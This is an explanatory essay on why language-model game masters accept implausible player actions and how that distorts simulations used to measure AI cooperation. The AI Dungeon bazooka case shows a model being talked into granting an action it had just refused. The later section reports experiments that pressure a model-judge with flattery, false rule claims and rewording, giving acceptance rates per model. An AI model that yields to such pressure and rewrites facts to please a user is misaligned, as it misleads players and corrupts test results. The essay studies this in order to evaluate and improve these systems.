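# Why language-model game masters accept implausible actions, and what that does to tests of cooperation

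## How a language-model game master turns an attempt into an event

A language-model game master is a computer program that uses a large language model to run a simulated world. Human players, or other language models playing characters (agents), describe in ordinary language what they try to do, and the game master determines what happens. The term comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one participant narrates the scene, plays the minor characters and rules on what everyone else attempts. Game companies use language-model game masters for entertainment. Researchers use them to run small artificial societies in which agents bargain, campaign for office or decide whether to join a strike, and some use the outcome to measure how well an AI system cooperates. Using the outcome this way assumes that the game master rejects actions that should fail.

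A language-model game master can refuse an attempt and then accept it when the player rewords it. *PAYADOR* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from AI Dungeon, a commercial text game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. In part of a session from 15 April 2024, the player's character faces a mysterious figure in a clearing. The player checks the inventory, and the game lists a pistol and a police badge. The player reaches for a bazooka, and the game replies that there is none, only the pistol and the badge. The player then types that the character takes the bazooka from the right pocket of the bag, and the game confirms that the bazooka is in that pocket and has the character equip it.

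Nothing happened in the story between the second input and the third that could have put a weapon in the bag. The player simply insisted, and added a detail about where the thing was. It is a single exchange, printed because it went wrong, so it gives no idea how often such rulings occur, and the model behind it is by now an old one. But it isolates the problem well. Góngora and colleagues call the underlying task the world-update problem: given the state of a fictional world and the actions a player wants to perform, find the state that results. They describe language models as biased towards satisfying the player's expectations, even where this changes the world without reason, and they add that the models do not notice themselves doing it. (Their own remedy is to keep the inventory in program code and check it there.)

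### One turn in Concordia

Concordia, an open software library from Google DeepMind for building societies of agents, has internal workings that can be inspected, while AI Dungeon's are mostly hidden. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) describe Concordia's design in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Researchers still use the library. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) recreates laboratory experiments from psychology with it, and *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) uses it to model government institutions as agents.

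Concordia's game master keeps a memory, which is a growing file of sentences about what has happened, and a set of components that each describe one aspect of the world in words, such as where people are, what they own, or how much money they have. Players take their turns in random order. At the start of a turn, the game master updates the components and tells the player only what that player may know, so Alice learns her own location but not Bob's. The player replies with an attempted action in English, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master then combines the components into one text, reasons through intermediate steps, and writes an event statement, a sentence saying what happened. The 2023 paper gives the example of Alice going to the grocery store and meeting Bob in the cereal aisle. The game master adds the event statement to its memory, and the event counts as true from then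 on because later rulings start from it. The components are then updated to reflect the event, and the players who noticed it receive observations.

Vezhnevets and colleagues write the central step as

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the event statement at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action that the agent attempted. $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the current states of all the game master's components, and the formatting function $f^e$ arranges those states into text for the model. The language model is $p$, treated as a probability distribution over possible texts. The dot stands for the text to be produced, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". The equation means that the model receives a description of the world and the attempt, then samples a sentence about what happened.

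Because the event is a sample, the same attempt in the same circumstances can succeed in one run and fail in the next. The formula also has no term for whether the attempt is possible. Vezhnevets and colleagues expect the game master to check physical plausibility, but unless somebody programs a separate check, plausibility affects the event only through $p$. The description of the world may include the fact that Alice has no bazooka, but the model may not give that fact its proper weight.

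A grounded variable is a quantity, such as money or votes, that the simulation records and checks separately from the story text. The experimenter chooses which quantities to ground, and a component written in ordinary code tracks each one. In an economic simulation, the game master might stop an agent from paying more than it has and tell it that the action was invalid. Everything else exists only in the story text. If the code tracks coins but not fish, it can check whether a buyer has enough money for a barrel of fish, but not whether the barrel exists.

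The expression "world state" needs a definition that does not depend on what the model happens to write. Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, supply one from the older tradition of story planning. A world state $w$ is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, each of them a triple of subject, relation and object (Dana, owns, cart). An operation $\eta$ has three parts: the preconditions $Pre_\eta$, which must hold beforehand, the facts $Add_\eta$ that it makes true and the facts $Del_\eta$ that it ends. It is applicable only if all its preconditions are among the facts, $Pre_\eta \subseteq w$, and then the new state is

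$$Result(w, \eta) = (w \setminus Del_\eta) \cup Add_\eta$$

that is, the old facts without the ended ones and with the new ones added. What the player types is, in their words, "only a proposal", and it changes nothing until the manager of the story resolves it. Concordia's free-text rulings have no such explicit preconditions, but the notation gives an exact sense to the complaint about the bazooka. Taking a weapon out of a bag has the precondition that the weapon is in the bag. The game applied the operation without it.

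### Attempts in the form of accomplished facts

"Alex makes breakfast" is grammatically a report, and it counts as an attempt only because the game master is supposed to treat it as one. The difference matters little for breakfast. It matters more for "Dana sells Ravi twelve barrels of fish", which already implies that Dana has the fish, that Ravi agrees to the price and that the goods change hands. A model whose basic skill is continuing text can easily continue by having Ravi load the barrels onto a cart. To rule against the sale, the model must contradict a sentence in its own prompt.

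AI Dungeon rewrites a player's instruction as a statement that the character has acted. According to *The Do Mode*, a help page for players, the game puts "You" in front of the instruction, so that "Enter the throne room to meet the king" reaches the model as "You enter the throne room to meet the king." The page says the model will recognise this as an action the character has performed and narrate the outcome. The 2026 *AI Dungeon Guidebook*, from the game's operator, Latitude, still describes the same conversion. Another help page, *What is the Story mode and how do I use it?*, says that the game treats Story mode inputs exactly like the model's own output and that players can use them to "force story events to happen". This is sensible in a storytelling toy, but it means the player writes events directly and the model makes no ruling on them.

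In the text adventure *Intra*, the programmer Ian Bicking (2025) separated "what the player does" from "what the player attempts to do". Before the game resolves anything, a first call to the language model rewrites the player's input as an attempt. "Open the door" becomes a statement that the player attempts to open the door. If a player types that two characters, Marta and Ama, get into a disagreement, the game resolves only an attempt to provoke one. Bicking says the rewriting makes the game less suggestible but reports no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown.

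Wording can still influence a ruling after the verb is rewritten. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026), a study of models as referees in a horror role-playing game, treats each player's statement as an intent combined with a rhetorical style. The intent has one correct ruling. The style may be neutral, or it may appeal to authority, offer a spurious argument or leave something out. The study uses the term "rhetorical injection" for cases where the style, not the intent, leads the model to a wrong ruling. The bazooka session fits this description loosely. The player wrote every input as an accomplished fact, and the game refused one of them, so that form alone cannot explain the result. The later input also differed in confidence and circumstantial detail.

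### Wrong rulings in both directions

A false acceptance is a ruling that lets an action succeed when it should have failed. A false refusal is a ruling that blocks an action the referee should have allowed. Permissive adjudication is a referee's tendency to let attempts succeed when the world state or common sense should block them. A plausibility check is any step that decides whether an attempted action may succeed before it becomes an event. A consistency check is a plausibility check that program code performs against the recorded world state.

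Permissive refereeing resembles "yes, and", a rule that stage improvisers deliberately teach. *Grounding Conversations with Improvised Dialogues* (2020), which had paid annotators collect such replies from recorded performances, defines a "yes, and" as a response that accepts, openly or by implication, what a partner has said and adds new relevant information. Its instructions to the annotators give "I know you don't have $50" as an example of a reply that fails this test. Such a reply spoils an improvised scene, but the referee of a market has to give it when a player tries to spend money they don't have.

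In the fish sale, the game master might write that Dana and Ravi shake hands and Ravi drives off with twelve barrels, even though Dana has never owned any fish. This is a false acceptance. Grounding the money does not prevent it, because the code only confirms that Ravi has forty coins and moves them to Dana. The game master can also make the reverse error and block an honest sale, if Dana bought fish yesterday but the summary given to the game master omits the purchase.

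Persuasion is a different problem because another character decides the outcome. Suppose an agent named Mara writes that she convinces the village elder to send ten men to the wall, and the event statement reports that the elder agrees. If the elder is also an agent, the game master has made the elder's decision for it. Mara controls only what she says. A game master that declares the elder unmoved before the elder has heard the argument also takes over that decision, and commits a false refusal. The simulation in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* has a consent check that stops one agent from forcing another to act, which is the only structural intervention its game master makes. Even if the elder sincerely agrees, the men still have to be sent. A survey of the field, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), states that a game engine must distinguish promises that characters speak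 from actions that the engine has accepted.

In a theft the referee has to rule twice. Suppose an agent lifts a purse from a busy market stall. The game master decides whether the hand comes away with the purse, and then it decides who saw. In Concordia the second decision has its own formula,

$$\mathbf{o}^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}))$$

where $\mathbf{o}^i_{t+1}$ is what player $i$ observes and $f^o$ arranges the updated components into a prompt for that purpose. If the game master judges that a player did not observe the event, that player receives nothing. A referee who is lenient at both steps therefore produces a theft that succeeds and that no victim can answer, since the victim's agent never reads about it.

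The chance that a referee lets a given kind of attempt succeed is its acceptance probability. For theft the symbol is $s$, and in the terms of Concordia's event formula

$$s = \Pr(e_t \text{ reports a successful theft} \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t = \text{theft})$$

The chance of going unnoticed is a separate quantity. A low $s$ can also be wrong. Stealing from an unlocked house at night, with the owner away, ought to work fairly often, and a model that blocks it because stealing is wrong has made a false refusal. The right value depends on the lock, the hour and the people nearby, and for most scenarios nobody has written it down. Theft and persuasion differ in this way from the bazooka case, where the record showed that there was no bazooka.

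Permissive rulings may be partly due to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the person addressing it at the expense of accuracy or rules. But the definition of permissive adjudication concerns only the rulings, so it also covers a referee who is lenient for another reason, such as a prompt that asks for a good story.

### A good story, a faithful model, a fair test

Whether leniency is a fault depends on what the game master is for. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) distinguished three aims that people bring to systems like Concordia. They adapted the scheme from one that the game designer Ron Edwards proposed for tabletop players in 2004. The Dramatist wants a good story, with coherent plots and characters worth following. The Simulationist wants a faithful model of some part of the world, in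 Edwards's phrase a "little pocket universe without fudging". The Evaluationist wants a fair test of which AI systems perform better, which requires standard scenarios, clear measures of success and reproducible results.

The 2025 paper lists flexible resolution mechanisms among the features that suit the Dramatist. These are ways of settling actions that put narrative satisfaction above procedural consistency. The paper adds that this flexibility may undermine the physical consistency that a Simulationist prizes. Vezhnevets and colleagues do not treat this trade-off as a defect of the software. They argue that no single scenario can serve all three aims equally well, so its designer has to choose. Concordia's users can let the game master write whatever its model generates, hold it to hard-coded limits, or choose anything in between.

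In *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting*, Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara (2025) published their instructions for a Concordia game master running on Llama 3.1. The game master must decide whether each action is valid under the fifth-edition rules and keep the state of the world consistent. The instructions also include a reminder that this is a game and that it "should be fun for the players". The two demands are probably compatible most of the time, but they conflict when a player reaches for a weapon that is not there, and the prompt does not specify which takes priority.

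The 2025 paper explains the drawbacks of flexibility for the Simulationist but not for the Evaluationist, though they are at least as serious for a test. Its example of the Evaluationist aim is the 2024 Concordia Contest, for which 25 teams submitted agents, all running on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents haggled over prices, organised strikes and negotiated an alliance between two villages, and that the organisers marked four of the five environments in advance as calling for persuasion. The game master mediated the agents' attempts, determined what happened and computed the scores. In such a design, a generous ruling can directly affect an agent's measured ability to cooperate. If the game master is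 equally generous to everyone, the contestants still compete on equal terms, though perhaps in a different game from the one the designers intended. If its generosity depends on how an attempt is worded, the test partly measures the agents' choice of words.

Three views of how a referee should treat attempted actions correspond roughly to these aims. On the first, the game master should accept what players attempt and build on it, which suits the Dramatist. On the second, a separate judge should decide what is plausible before anything becomes an event, as a Simulationist might prefer. On the third, program code should hold the facts and rules so that they are the same for every contestant, which is closest to what the Evaluationist needs. There are exceptions. Clerc and colleagues enforce preconditions in code for interactive stories, and a Simulationist who studies prices has good reason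 to track money in code.

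## The case for accepting what players attempt

The case for lenient game masters begins with improvised theatre, where a flat "no" visibly damages a scene. *Impro* (Johnstone, 1981), a drama teacher's account of how actors learn to invent scenes, calls anything an actor does an "offer". A partner can accept the offer or block it, which means doing anything that stops the action from developing or cancels the first actor's premise. Johnstone thinks that beginners block because they are frightened. Saying no gives them time to think of a better idea, and most people are good at it because it keeps trouble away in ordinary life, though trouble is what a theatre audience has paid to see.

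In one of Johnstone's classroom scenes, a patient complains about a leg and the doctor proposes to amputate. The patient objects, then brings up a growth on the arm, and the student playing the doctor gets discouraged. Johnstone explains what went wrong and has them start again. On the second try, the patient replies that the doctor amputated that leg last time. The pain must be in a wooden leg, the diagnosis is woodworm, and when the patient's chair collapses, the doctor cries that it is spreading to the furniture.

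The second version is much better, and it works by changing the facts. As far as anyone knew, the patient had two ordinary legs until a line of dialogue made one of them wooden. On a stage this causes no problem. *Grounding Conversations with Improvised Dialogues* points out that improvisers usually have no script and little or no scenery, so no objective reality grounds the scene and the actors have to build a shared world out of what they say. They can do that only if they accept each other's assertions.

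The rule is narrower than its slogan, however. In Johnstone's example, a servant refuses an employer's order to leave. The refusal isn't a block, because the servant has accepted both the job and the quarrel. The improvisation teacher Jimmy Carrane similarly writes in *Is It OK to Say 'No' In an Improv Scene?* that performers have to agree to the reality of the situation, but everything else is negotiable. He reprints a passage by another teacher, Will Hines, in which a stranger on a bus suggests robbing a bank. The character may say no, provided that the actor stays open to persuasion. *Grounding Conversations with Improvised Dialogues* also found such replies in real dialogue, classifying 7% of a sample of 200 "yes, and" exchanges as "yes-buts", which respect the established reality without taking up the partner's suggestion.

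By this rule, the game master has to accept that Mara made her speech to the village elder, but the elder may still turn her down. A game master who lets every attempt succeed goes further than the improvisers do, which is easy to miss when a player describes an attempt as if it had already succeeded.

### Sensible ideas and fixed commands

Computer games gave players a different reason to want a referee who says yes. In older text adventures, the player types a command and a parser, the part of the program that interprets typed input, matches it against verbs and objects that the author programmed. *>JUSTIFY, HEIGHTEN, SAY YES* (Labrande, 2015), an essay by a writer of such games who also performs improvised theatre, describes their failures as blocks in the theatrical sense. A room description mentions an object, but the game responds as if it weren't there. The text mentions a noise, but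 a player who types "listen" gets a stock message. In "guess-the-verb" problems, the player has the right idea but not the one wording the program accepts. Labrande compares this to an improviser who rejects a partner's line for lacking the magic words.

These players proposed something that made sense in the scene, but the program had no code for it. Labrande says that players soon become bored because nothing happens, and frustrated because the game had implied that anything could happen. Some older games made matters worse by mocking the player or killing the character for a wrong command.

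Labrande doesn't want games to grant every request. A well-written refusal can acknowledge a good guess, explain why the character wouldn't do such a thing, or add some background, so the player at least knows the idea was recognised. But somebody has to write each reply in advance, and players will always think of something the writer didn't anticipate.

*Aisle*, a one-move game that Labrande discusses, accepts and justifies every input its author provided for. It does this by changing who the main character is, so the personality varies wildly with the action the player chooses. Labrande links this to the game's length, since justifying a single action is feasible, but a long series of actions would require one personality that explains them all. This problem is severe in a simulated society, because each accepted event remains true for every later turn.

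### The argument from player freedom

With language models, developers no longer had to anticipate each action a player might try. In December 2019, Nick Walton released AI Dungeon 2, which ran on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its announcement promised that players could do anything they could express in language, without being limited by the developer's imagination. Walton told Game Developer that the game could respond to almost any action and gave players more freedom than any earlier game. PC Gamer's *This AI writes a text adventure while you play it* compared it with older games, in which players had to guess the command the designer had in mind, and said that here they could write plain English and get results.

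A serious argument for leniency follows from this. Open-ended play is valuable because players can attempt actions that nobody listed beforehand. A plausibility check has to compare an attempt with a rule, a record or a general sense of what usually happens, and original ideas are the least likely to match. A strict game master is therefore most likely to reject the inventions that justify using a language model at all. Wrongly refusing an idea also does more harm than wrongly accepting one. If the game master accepts a silly idea, the story can incorporate it, as the doctor's scene did with the wooden leg. A wrong refusal ends that line of invention, and the player may not try another.

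Two steps in this argument are weaker than they look. Walton claimed that the game could *respond* to almost any action, but a response can be that the action fails. The unequal harms also depend on the player being alone. A solitary player who pulls a bazooka out of a bag harms nobody else, but if Dana sells fish that don't exist, the honest fishmonger at the next stall loses a customer.

Some evidence supports the claim that open input produces invention. Peng, Quaye and colleagues (2024), in *Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative*, recruited 28 gamers to play a text-adventure mystery with a fixed premise, in which they could talk freely with characters that GPT-4 generated. GPT-4 then converted the play logs into a graph of story events, which included events that were not in the original narrative. The researchers thought some of these could be fun, and the players who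 created the most tended to enjoy discovery and experimentation in games. This is good evidence that free conversation produces invention, but weaker evidence that lenient rulings do, because the players could not change the mystery's premise.

### A static and an agentic game master

Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025), at Aalborg University in Denmark, made a more direct comparison in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*. They built two versions of a solo role-playing game called ChatRPG. The static version sent GPT-4 instructions and the whole history of the game, and GPT-4 wrote what happened next. The agentic version divided the work between two language-model agents. A Narrator decided outcomes and could call small programs that settled combat, injury and healing, while an Archivist kept a record of characters and places.

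In an earlier pilot study of the static version, all eight players wanted to play again and felt that the story adapted well to what they typed. They also complained about its main fault: the number of enemies or items would change, and the game master sometimes forgot an object they had just picked up.

Twelve players (eleven men and one woman, aged 21 to 30) tried both versions, with the order balanced across the group. They explored, talked to a character, fought an enemy and healed themselves, then filled in a questionnaire with fourteen measures, eight of them from a standard instrument scored from −3 to 3. The agentic version had the higher average on all fourteen. Jørgensen and colleagues count nine of the differences as statistically significant, including willingness to play again, whose p-value of 0.050 is right at the threshold. With so few players and so many tests, the individual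 results are fragile. If the threshold were divided by fourteen, a common and strict correction, at most one difference would remain significant.

Players of the static version felt free but not skilful. Of its fourteen scores, the best was for autonomy, at 2.17, and the worst was for mastery, the sense of being good at the game, at 0.68. In the agentic version, mastery rose to 2.33, the largest change in the study. Autonomy also rose, to 2.67, though not significantly, so the added structure at least did not make players feel noticeably less free.

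In interviews, many players said the static game master was too permissive. One said that the characters in the agentic version would not just accept anything. Another felt guided by the game master in the agentic version but felt they were guiding it in the static one. A few preferred the static version because its rich descriptions suited them when they wanted to sit back and read.

Permissiveness was only one of many differences between the versions, so the study can't isolate its effect. The static game master was also unexpectedly harsh at times. If players didn't describe an attack in detail, their character might stumble or hurt itself, and one player tripped while trying to kick a ball. OpenAI's content filters also interrupted fights for reasons unrelated to the story, and Jørgensen and colleagues report that these interruptions reduced players' sense of agency. Defenders of leniency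 can fairly cite both problems as examples of how arbitrary refusals affect players.

### Steering a player back

ChatRPG v3, the next version of the game, tries a middle course that its developers call redirection. It runs a pre-written adventure, and when a player attempts something that would break the plot or the logic of the world, the game master steers the player back and tries to avoid flat denial. The developers drew up six strategies and asked five experienced human game masters to rank them. They then tested four, including flat denial as a baseline, on twelve players. Each player played three scenes, in which the character tried to bypass a puzzle, get rid of a giant spider in an unintended way and mistreat a friendly wizard. For each attempt, the player rated how appropriate all four responses were.

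| Strategy | What the player gets | Average rank from game masters (1 is best) | Average rating from players (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information | A hint or warning that makes the idea look unwise | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| Influence of a character | A companion objects, pleads or warns | 2.4 | 1.94 |
| In-world consequences | A view of what the action would lead to | 2.4 | 2.19 |
| Illusion of choice | Every route leads to the same event | 4.0 | not tested |
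| Humour | A joke about the failed attempt | 5.0 | not tested |
| Hard denial | A bare refusal, such as a door that stays shut | 5.0 | −2.03 |

Players also chose a favourite strategy in each scene. Of the 36 choices, 18 went to in-world consequences and none to hard denial. The gap in ratings between hard denial and each of the other three strategies was large and statistically clear, while the differences among those three were small.

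Players plainly hated the flat refusal, but the other three responses didn't let the action succeed either, so this is weaker support for leniency than it first seems. The favourite strategy, as the developers implemented it, showed the player a vision of what the forbidden act would lead to, then continued the story as if the act had not happened. One player remarked that the game still denied the action but let the player experience it. The twelve players were comparing a bare refusal with three fuller ones, and they preferred refusals that gave a reason and did something with their idea. Labrande recommended something similar for games with fixed commands. The finding weakens the claim that a refusal must stop players from developing an idea.

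In the same project, however, players gave the third version lower average scores than the second had received for autonomy, ease of control, mastery, immersion and how well the story adapted to them. Different people rated the two versions, so the developers ran no statistical test. The third version also confined players to a prepared adventure, whereas the second let them define their own. Still, the argument from freedom predicts such a drop. Most players said in interviews that they accepted the limits, partly because they had agreed to play a prepared story. One who tried to summon a fire giant thought it fair that the character only knew low-level magic.

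### When success is never in doubt

People who like open-ended play also complain that permissive game masters make dull games. Bicking, who wanted *Intra* to allow solutions no other player had found, describes play driven entirely by the story as "a kind of hedonistic nihilism". The player can redirect the plot at will, and the real game becomes setting up the story so that success is the only satisfying continuation. Bicking calls such a set-up a narrative demand, and gives the example "I gloat after disarming my opponent". Owning an object also matters very little if the model can invent whatever a player needs.

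Players also learn from failed attempts. Bicking compares the best text-adventure puzzles to the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which each wrong guess reveals part of the answer. A game master that accepts the first guess removes this chance to learn, which may be one reason the static ChatRPG scored so poorly on mastery.

The improvisers' own rule supports this complaint, since granting a request at once can be as bad for a scene as refusing it. Johnstone imagines a scene that opens with a woman begging Sir Jasper to unhand her. Her partner says all right, she can do as she likes. Although he grants her request, Johnstone classes the reply as probably a block, because it gets a laugh and leaves the actors nothing to build on. An elder who sends ten men to the wall as soon as Mara speaks is making the same mistake.

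Even on the critics' view, a game master can be lenient in places. The first obstacle in *Intra* is a locked door, and Bicking instructs the model that practically any attempt to unlock it succeeds. A designer who wants the player to get into the building doesn't need suspense at the entrance. The critics want uncertainty at the points where the outcome matters to the player, and choosing those points is a matter of taste and pacing.

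A ruling made on those grounds can be excellent storytelling and still be useless as a measurement. Suppose Ravi pays for his twelve barrels, opens the first and finds it full of sand. This makes a better story than a smooth sale or a flat refusal, since Dana is now a swindler and Ravi has a grievance. But the simulated market now contains twelve barrels that didn't exist before and a fraud that Dana's agent never attempted. Similarly, a good narrator might let a thief get away with a purse when the scene has gone slack and have the thief caught when a chase would be more fun. The acceptance probability $s$ then depends on the pacing of the story as well as on the crowd and the light.

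Defenders of leniency can concede all this and keep their position, because AI Dungeon 2 offered players freedom, not accuracy. Johnstone writes that good improvisers accept every offer, "which is something no 'normal' person would do". But someone who builds an artificial society to measure how often its members cheat, haggle or give in needs those members to be able to say no.

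## The case for a separate judge of plausibility

If the members of a simulated society can refuse, the game master must also be able to reject implausible actions. On the second view of refereeing, a language model already knows enough to do this, but it accepts many such actions because it isn't asked the right question. The model usually decides the outcome and narrates it in one step, so the outcome can depend on what reads well. The remedy is to ask the model first whether the attempt works, and to have it write the story only after it has answered.

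A language model is useful for judging plausibility because its common sense covers cases no designer would think to list. It can recognise that one person can't carry twelve barrels, that a shop is probably shut at midnight, and that a purse on a counter is easier to take than one under a coat. When Vezhnevets and colleagues list the jobs a language model does in their kind of simulation, applying common sense to situations comes first.

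In the notation of Concordia's event formula, a separate judge adds one draw before the event:

$$v_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^v(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t), \qquad e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t, v_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the verdict, and $f^v$ arranges the facts into a prompt for the judge. The event $e_t$ now depends on both the verdict and the attempt. The formula doesn't force the narrator to follow the verdict, but the narrator is much more likely to describe a failure when its prompt already contains one.

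Human game masters work in this order too. *Skill Check* (2023), an earlier paper by Góngora, Chiruzzo and two colleagues, describes how the game master narrates a situation, a player describes an action, and the game master checks whether the action is feasible before narrating the outcome. To test a model on this, the researchers gave it a situation and an action that contradicted the situation. In one example, flames cover a door and a fire extinguisher is nearby. The player can hardly move and can't use anything from the backpack, but takes a bucket of water out of it anyway. The model wrote that the player grabs the bucket and realises there isn't nearly enough water to put out the flames completely.

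The researchers marked this as a failure. The model kept the fire burning, but it should have refused to give the player the bucket. The player now has the bucket and can use it for something else on the next turn. A judge therefore has to consider whether the character can begin the action, as well as whether the action achieves its aim.

### A question inside the narrator's prompt

The mildest design keeps a single model and a single call, and adds questions about success to the narrator's prompt. Bicking calls this guided thinking. Before *Intra* describes the result of an attempt, the model answers seven questions in a fixed order. It first considers whether the action is possible and whether the player's own character performs it, then whether the action is trivially easy. If it isn't, the model describes what success would look like, then failure. It names what makes the action hard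 or easy and picks one of five ratings, from very easy to very hard. It then chooses between success and failure, given a random dice roll. Finally, it lists any changes to the game's recorded state.

Bicking gives two reasons for the order. A model is more neutral in choosing between two outcomes after it has written both down, and it is much more likely to use an answer later if it had to state that answer explicitly. These are one developer's observations from building one game, but they fit how language models work, since each sentence a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from.

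Two of Bicking's instructions work against strictness, however. The prompt tells the model that opening doors, picking things up and other simple actions "should always succeed". It also lets the model ignore the dice roll and decide "based on plot or other factors". The first instruction is reasonable in a game, because players don't enjoy failing at simple actions at random. But it makes success the default for any action the model considers simple.

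*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* uses a different prompt, which tells the referee to call for a dice roll if and only if the situation implies meaningful risk or difficulty. Otherwise, routine actions automatically succeed and impossible ones automatically fail. This wording treats impossible actions as a separate category and bases the default on risk, not on how simple the movement is. The 22 models in that study were still sometimes lenient, granting success without a roll in about 9% of the cases that needed one.

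The package page for *Concordia* gives a physical plausibility check as its example of how the game master handles an intended action. That test is narrow, because the village elder granting Mara her ten men is physically plausible, so her attempt passes regardless of what the elder's own agent would have decided. Bicking's first question handles this case better because it also covers whether the player's own character performs the action.

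Suppose Ravi tries to take Dana's purse from the counter of a market stall at noon, while Dana serves a customer and a crowd stands around. A sensible referee would call this possible but risky. Under *Intra*'s questions, the action is possible and Ravi performs it himself. The model can go wrong on the next question, because the prompt includes a rule that picking things up always succeeds. If the model treats the theft as simply picking something up, the acceptance probability $s$ is 1 regardless of the crowd.

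If the model treats Ravi's action as a theft, it will probably set a chase as the consequence of failure, rate the attempt "hard" and check the roll. Even if the roll is bad, the model may let Ravi escape because the story has been slow. The record will then contain a rating of "hard" beside a success that had nothing to do with it.

### How CriticaLLM's judge works

A stricter design uses a second model, which writes no story, to judge whether an action is plausible. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete game master built this way. The system is older than the paper, which appeared in October 2026. *Large Language Models as RPG Game Masters*, a master's thesis by Vanwichelen and Berlaimont (2025), explains the judge in more detail and reports the same player survey.

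The game follows simplified Dungeons & Dragons rules. A party of heroes explores three rooms, fights the creatures there and meets a final boss. The program draws each room as a map of squares and keeps track of where everyone stands. On their turn, players move a character and then type whatever they want it to do. One language model narrates, and another acts as the judge.

The judge receives the player's text before the narrator does. Its prompt also contains a description of the character, the character's condition, what the characters can see in the room, and the current state of the game with a short summary of the story. The judge then checks whether the player is acting according to the role, whether the text describes an action, whether that action is consistent with the current state, and whether the player is trying to open a chest or a door. Under the prompt's rules, a character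 can open a chest only when standing next to it and a door only when carrying a key, and players may not use the text box to ask questions.

The judge rules each attempt valid or invalid. If it is valid, the program passes the text to the narrator, together with the theme, a plot summary, a description of the room and the last three phases of play. In exploration the narrator then writes what happens, while in combat a twenty-sided die decides the outcome. If the attempt is invalid, it never reaches the narrator. The judge gives the player a short explanation, and the player can then type something else.

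These checks make up a large share of the prompts sent to language models. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont report an average of 218 prompts per game, about 90 of which checked what players had typed. During exploration, the average game had about 37 checks but 27 new scenes. Refusals probably explain part of that gap, though some accepted actions, such as going through a door, may have triggered a different kind of scene.

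For Ravi's theft, the judge has an easy task. The purse is within reach, stealing fits a fantasy market, and Ravi describes an action of his own, so the verdict should be valid. But this only establishes that Ravi may try. Outside combat, the outcome is then up to the narrator, which is as free to be generous as it was without a judge. The acceptance probability is now a product:

$$s = \Pr(\text{valid}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{valid})$$

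If the judge passes 95% of such thefts and the narrator lets 90% of those succeed, $s$ is about 0.86. To bring $s$ down to one in three without changing the narrator, the judge would have to reject more than 60% of these attempts, although every one of them is possible. It would then be passing some thefts and rejecting identical ones, either at random or for reasons unrelated to the crowd.

A yes-or-no judge therefore handles the bazooka example much better than the purse example. It can block an action whose preconditions aren't met, but it can't indicate that an action is allowed and will usually fail.

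### Players who argue with the judge

A judge that reads the player's own words may also respond to the player's phrasing. Berlaimont and colleagues tested this with actions the judge should have refused, such as opening a door without a key. They took several situations from real games, wrote a forbidden action for each, and rewrote it in persuasive ways without changing the action. They used eleven kinds of pressure, including emotional appeals, flattery, false claims about the rules and plain rewording. They wrote ten prompts for each kind and sent each prompt twenty times to each of four models acting as the judge (Gemma 2, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3), which comes to 2,200 rulings per model.

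The paper concludes that the judge could usually spot the manipulation, and that the manipulation worked much more often on Llama 3.3 than on Gemma 2. The thesis gives the figures, and the last column of the table uses its overall rates to calculate the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds, assuming each try is independent and succeeds at the model's average rate.

| Judge model | Forbidden actions accepted | Accepted after plain rewording | Kinds of pressure that ever worked (of 11) | At least one success in five tries |
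|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 8.0% | 25% | 2 | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.6% | 33% | 7 | 43% |
| Mistral Small | 12.0% | 27% | 6 | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 21.9% | 40% | 10 | 71% |

The largest of the four models, each from a different company, was the easiest to persuade. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont suggest that large models adapt too readily to small changes in wording, but this is only a guess because the four models differ in many ways besides size.

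Simply rewording the request was the most effective approach overall, which casts doubt on the idea that the model judges with common sense. Flattery gives the model something new to respond to, but rewording adds nothing, so a judge who understood the action would give the same verdict both times. The AI Dungeon player got the bazooka in much the same way.

The breakdown by kind of pressure should be read with caution. If each figure came from 200 rulings, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.5, but the thesis reports values such as 5.56% and 6.67%. These look like one in 18 and one in 15, so the actual samples may have been much smaller than described. Gemma 2's eleven separate rates also average about 4.5%, not 8.0%. The experiment included the forbidden actions in their original wording as a baseline, but the breakdown omits those results, so it doesn't show how often each judge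 would have made the same mistake without pressure. The gap between Llama 3.3 and the other three judges is large enough to take seriously, but the order of those three isn't reliable.

Berlaimont and colleagues conclude that they have shown the judge to be robust, while acknowledging its flaws. The nine experienced role-players who volunteered to try the game and fill in a questionnaire were less impressed. All nine had an action refused. Six said that the refusals were "rather" legitimate, two said rather not, one said no, and nobody chose a plain yes. Six found the checks at least fairly easy to bypass. Six thought the checks helped immersion, and three thought they didn't.

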